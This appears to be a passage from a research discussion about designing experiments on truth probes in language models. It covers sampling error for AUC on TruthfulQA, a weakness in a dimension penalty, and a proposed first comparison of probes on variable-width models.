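Two views predict almost the same results here. Distinguishing them would require changing how the training text groups true and false statements.

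Several views predict no change, so the experiment must be precise enough for that result to be informative. With one correct and one incorrect answer to each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, an AUC of about 0.90 has a sampling error of roughly 0.008. That is small enough to detect a difference of 0.03 between two copies, but not one of 0.01. Retraining also adds chance variation, so each target would need several copies trained from different random starts.

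The penalty also has a weakness, because a copy could double its dimension by adding variation that no later layer uses. This would still test whether irrelevant variation hides the signal from a probe, but it would be an unfair test of the opposing view that the extra dimensions describe the text's content. The researchers could check for this by testing whether classifiers at that layer had become better at detecting swapped words or implausibly ordered clauses.

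An easier first step would be to train truth probes on the two largest dense models from the variable-width study. Their average accuracy on eleven language tasks was similar, at 56.1 percent for the ordinary model and 57.2 percent for the variable-width one. If the probes had a similar AUC on both models, that would be evidence that a truth signal does not need the entropy collapse. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because the models differ in more than entropy.
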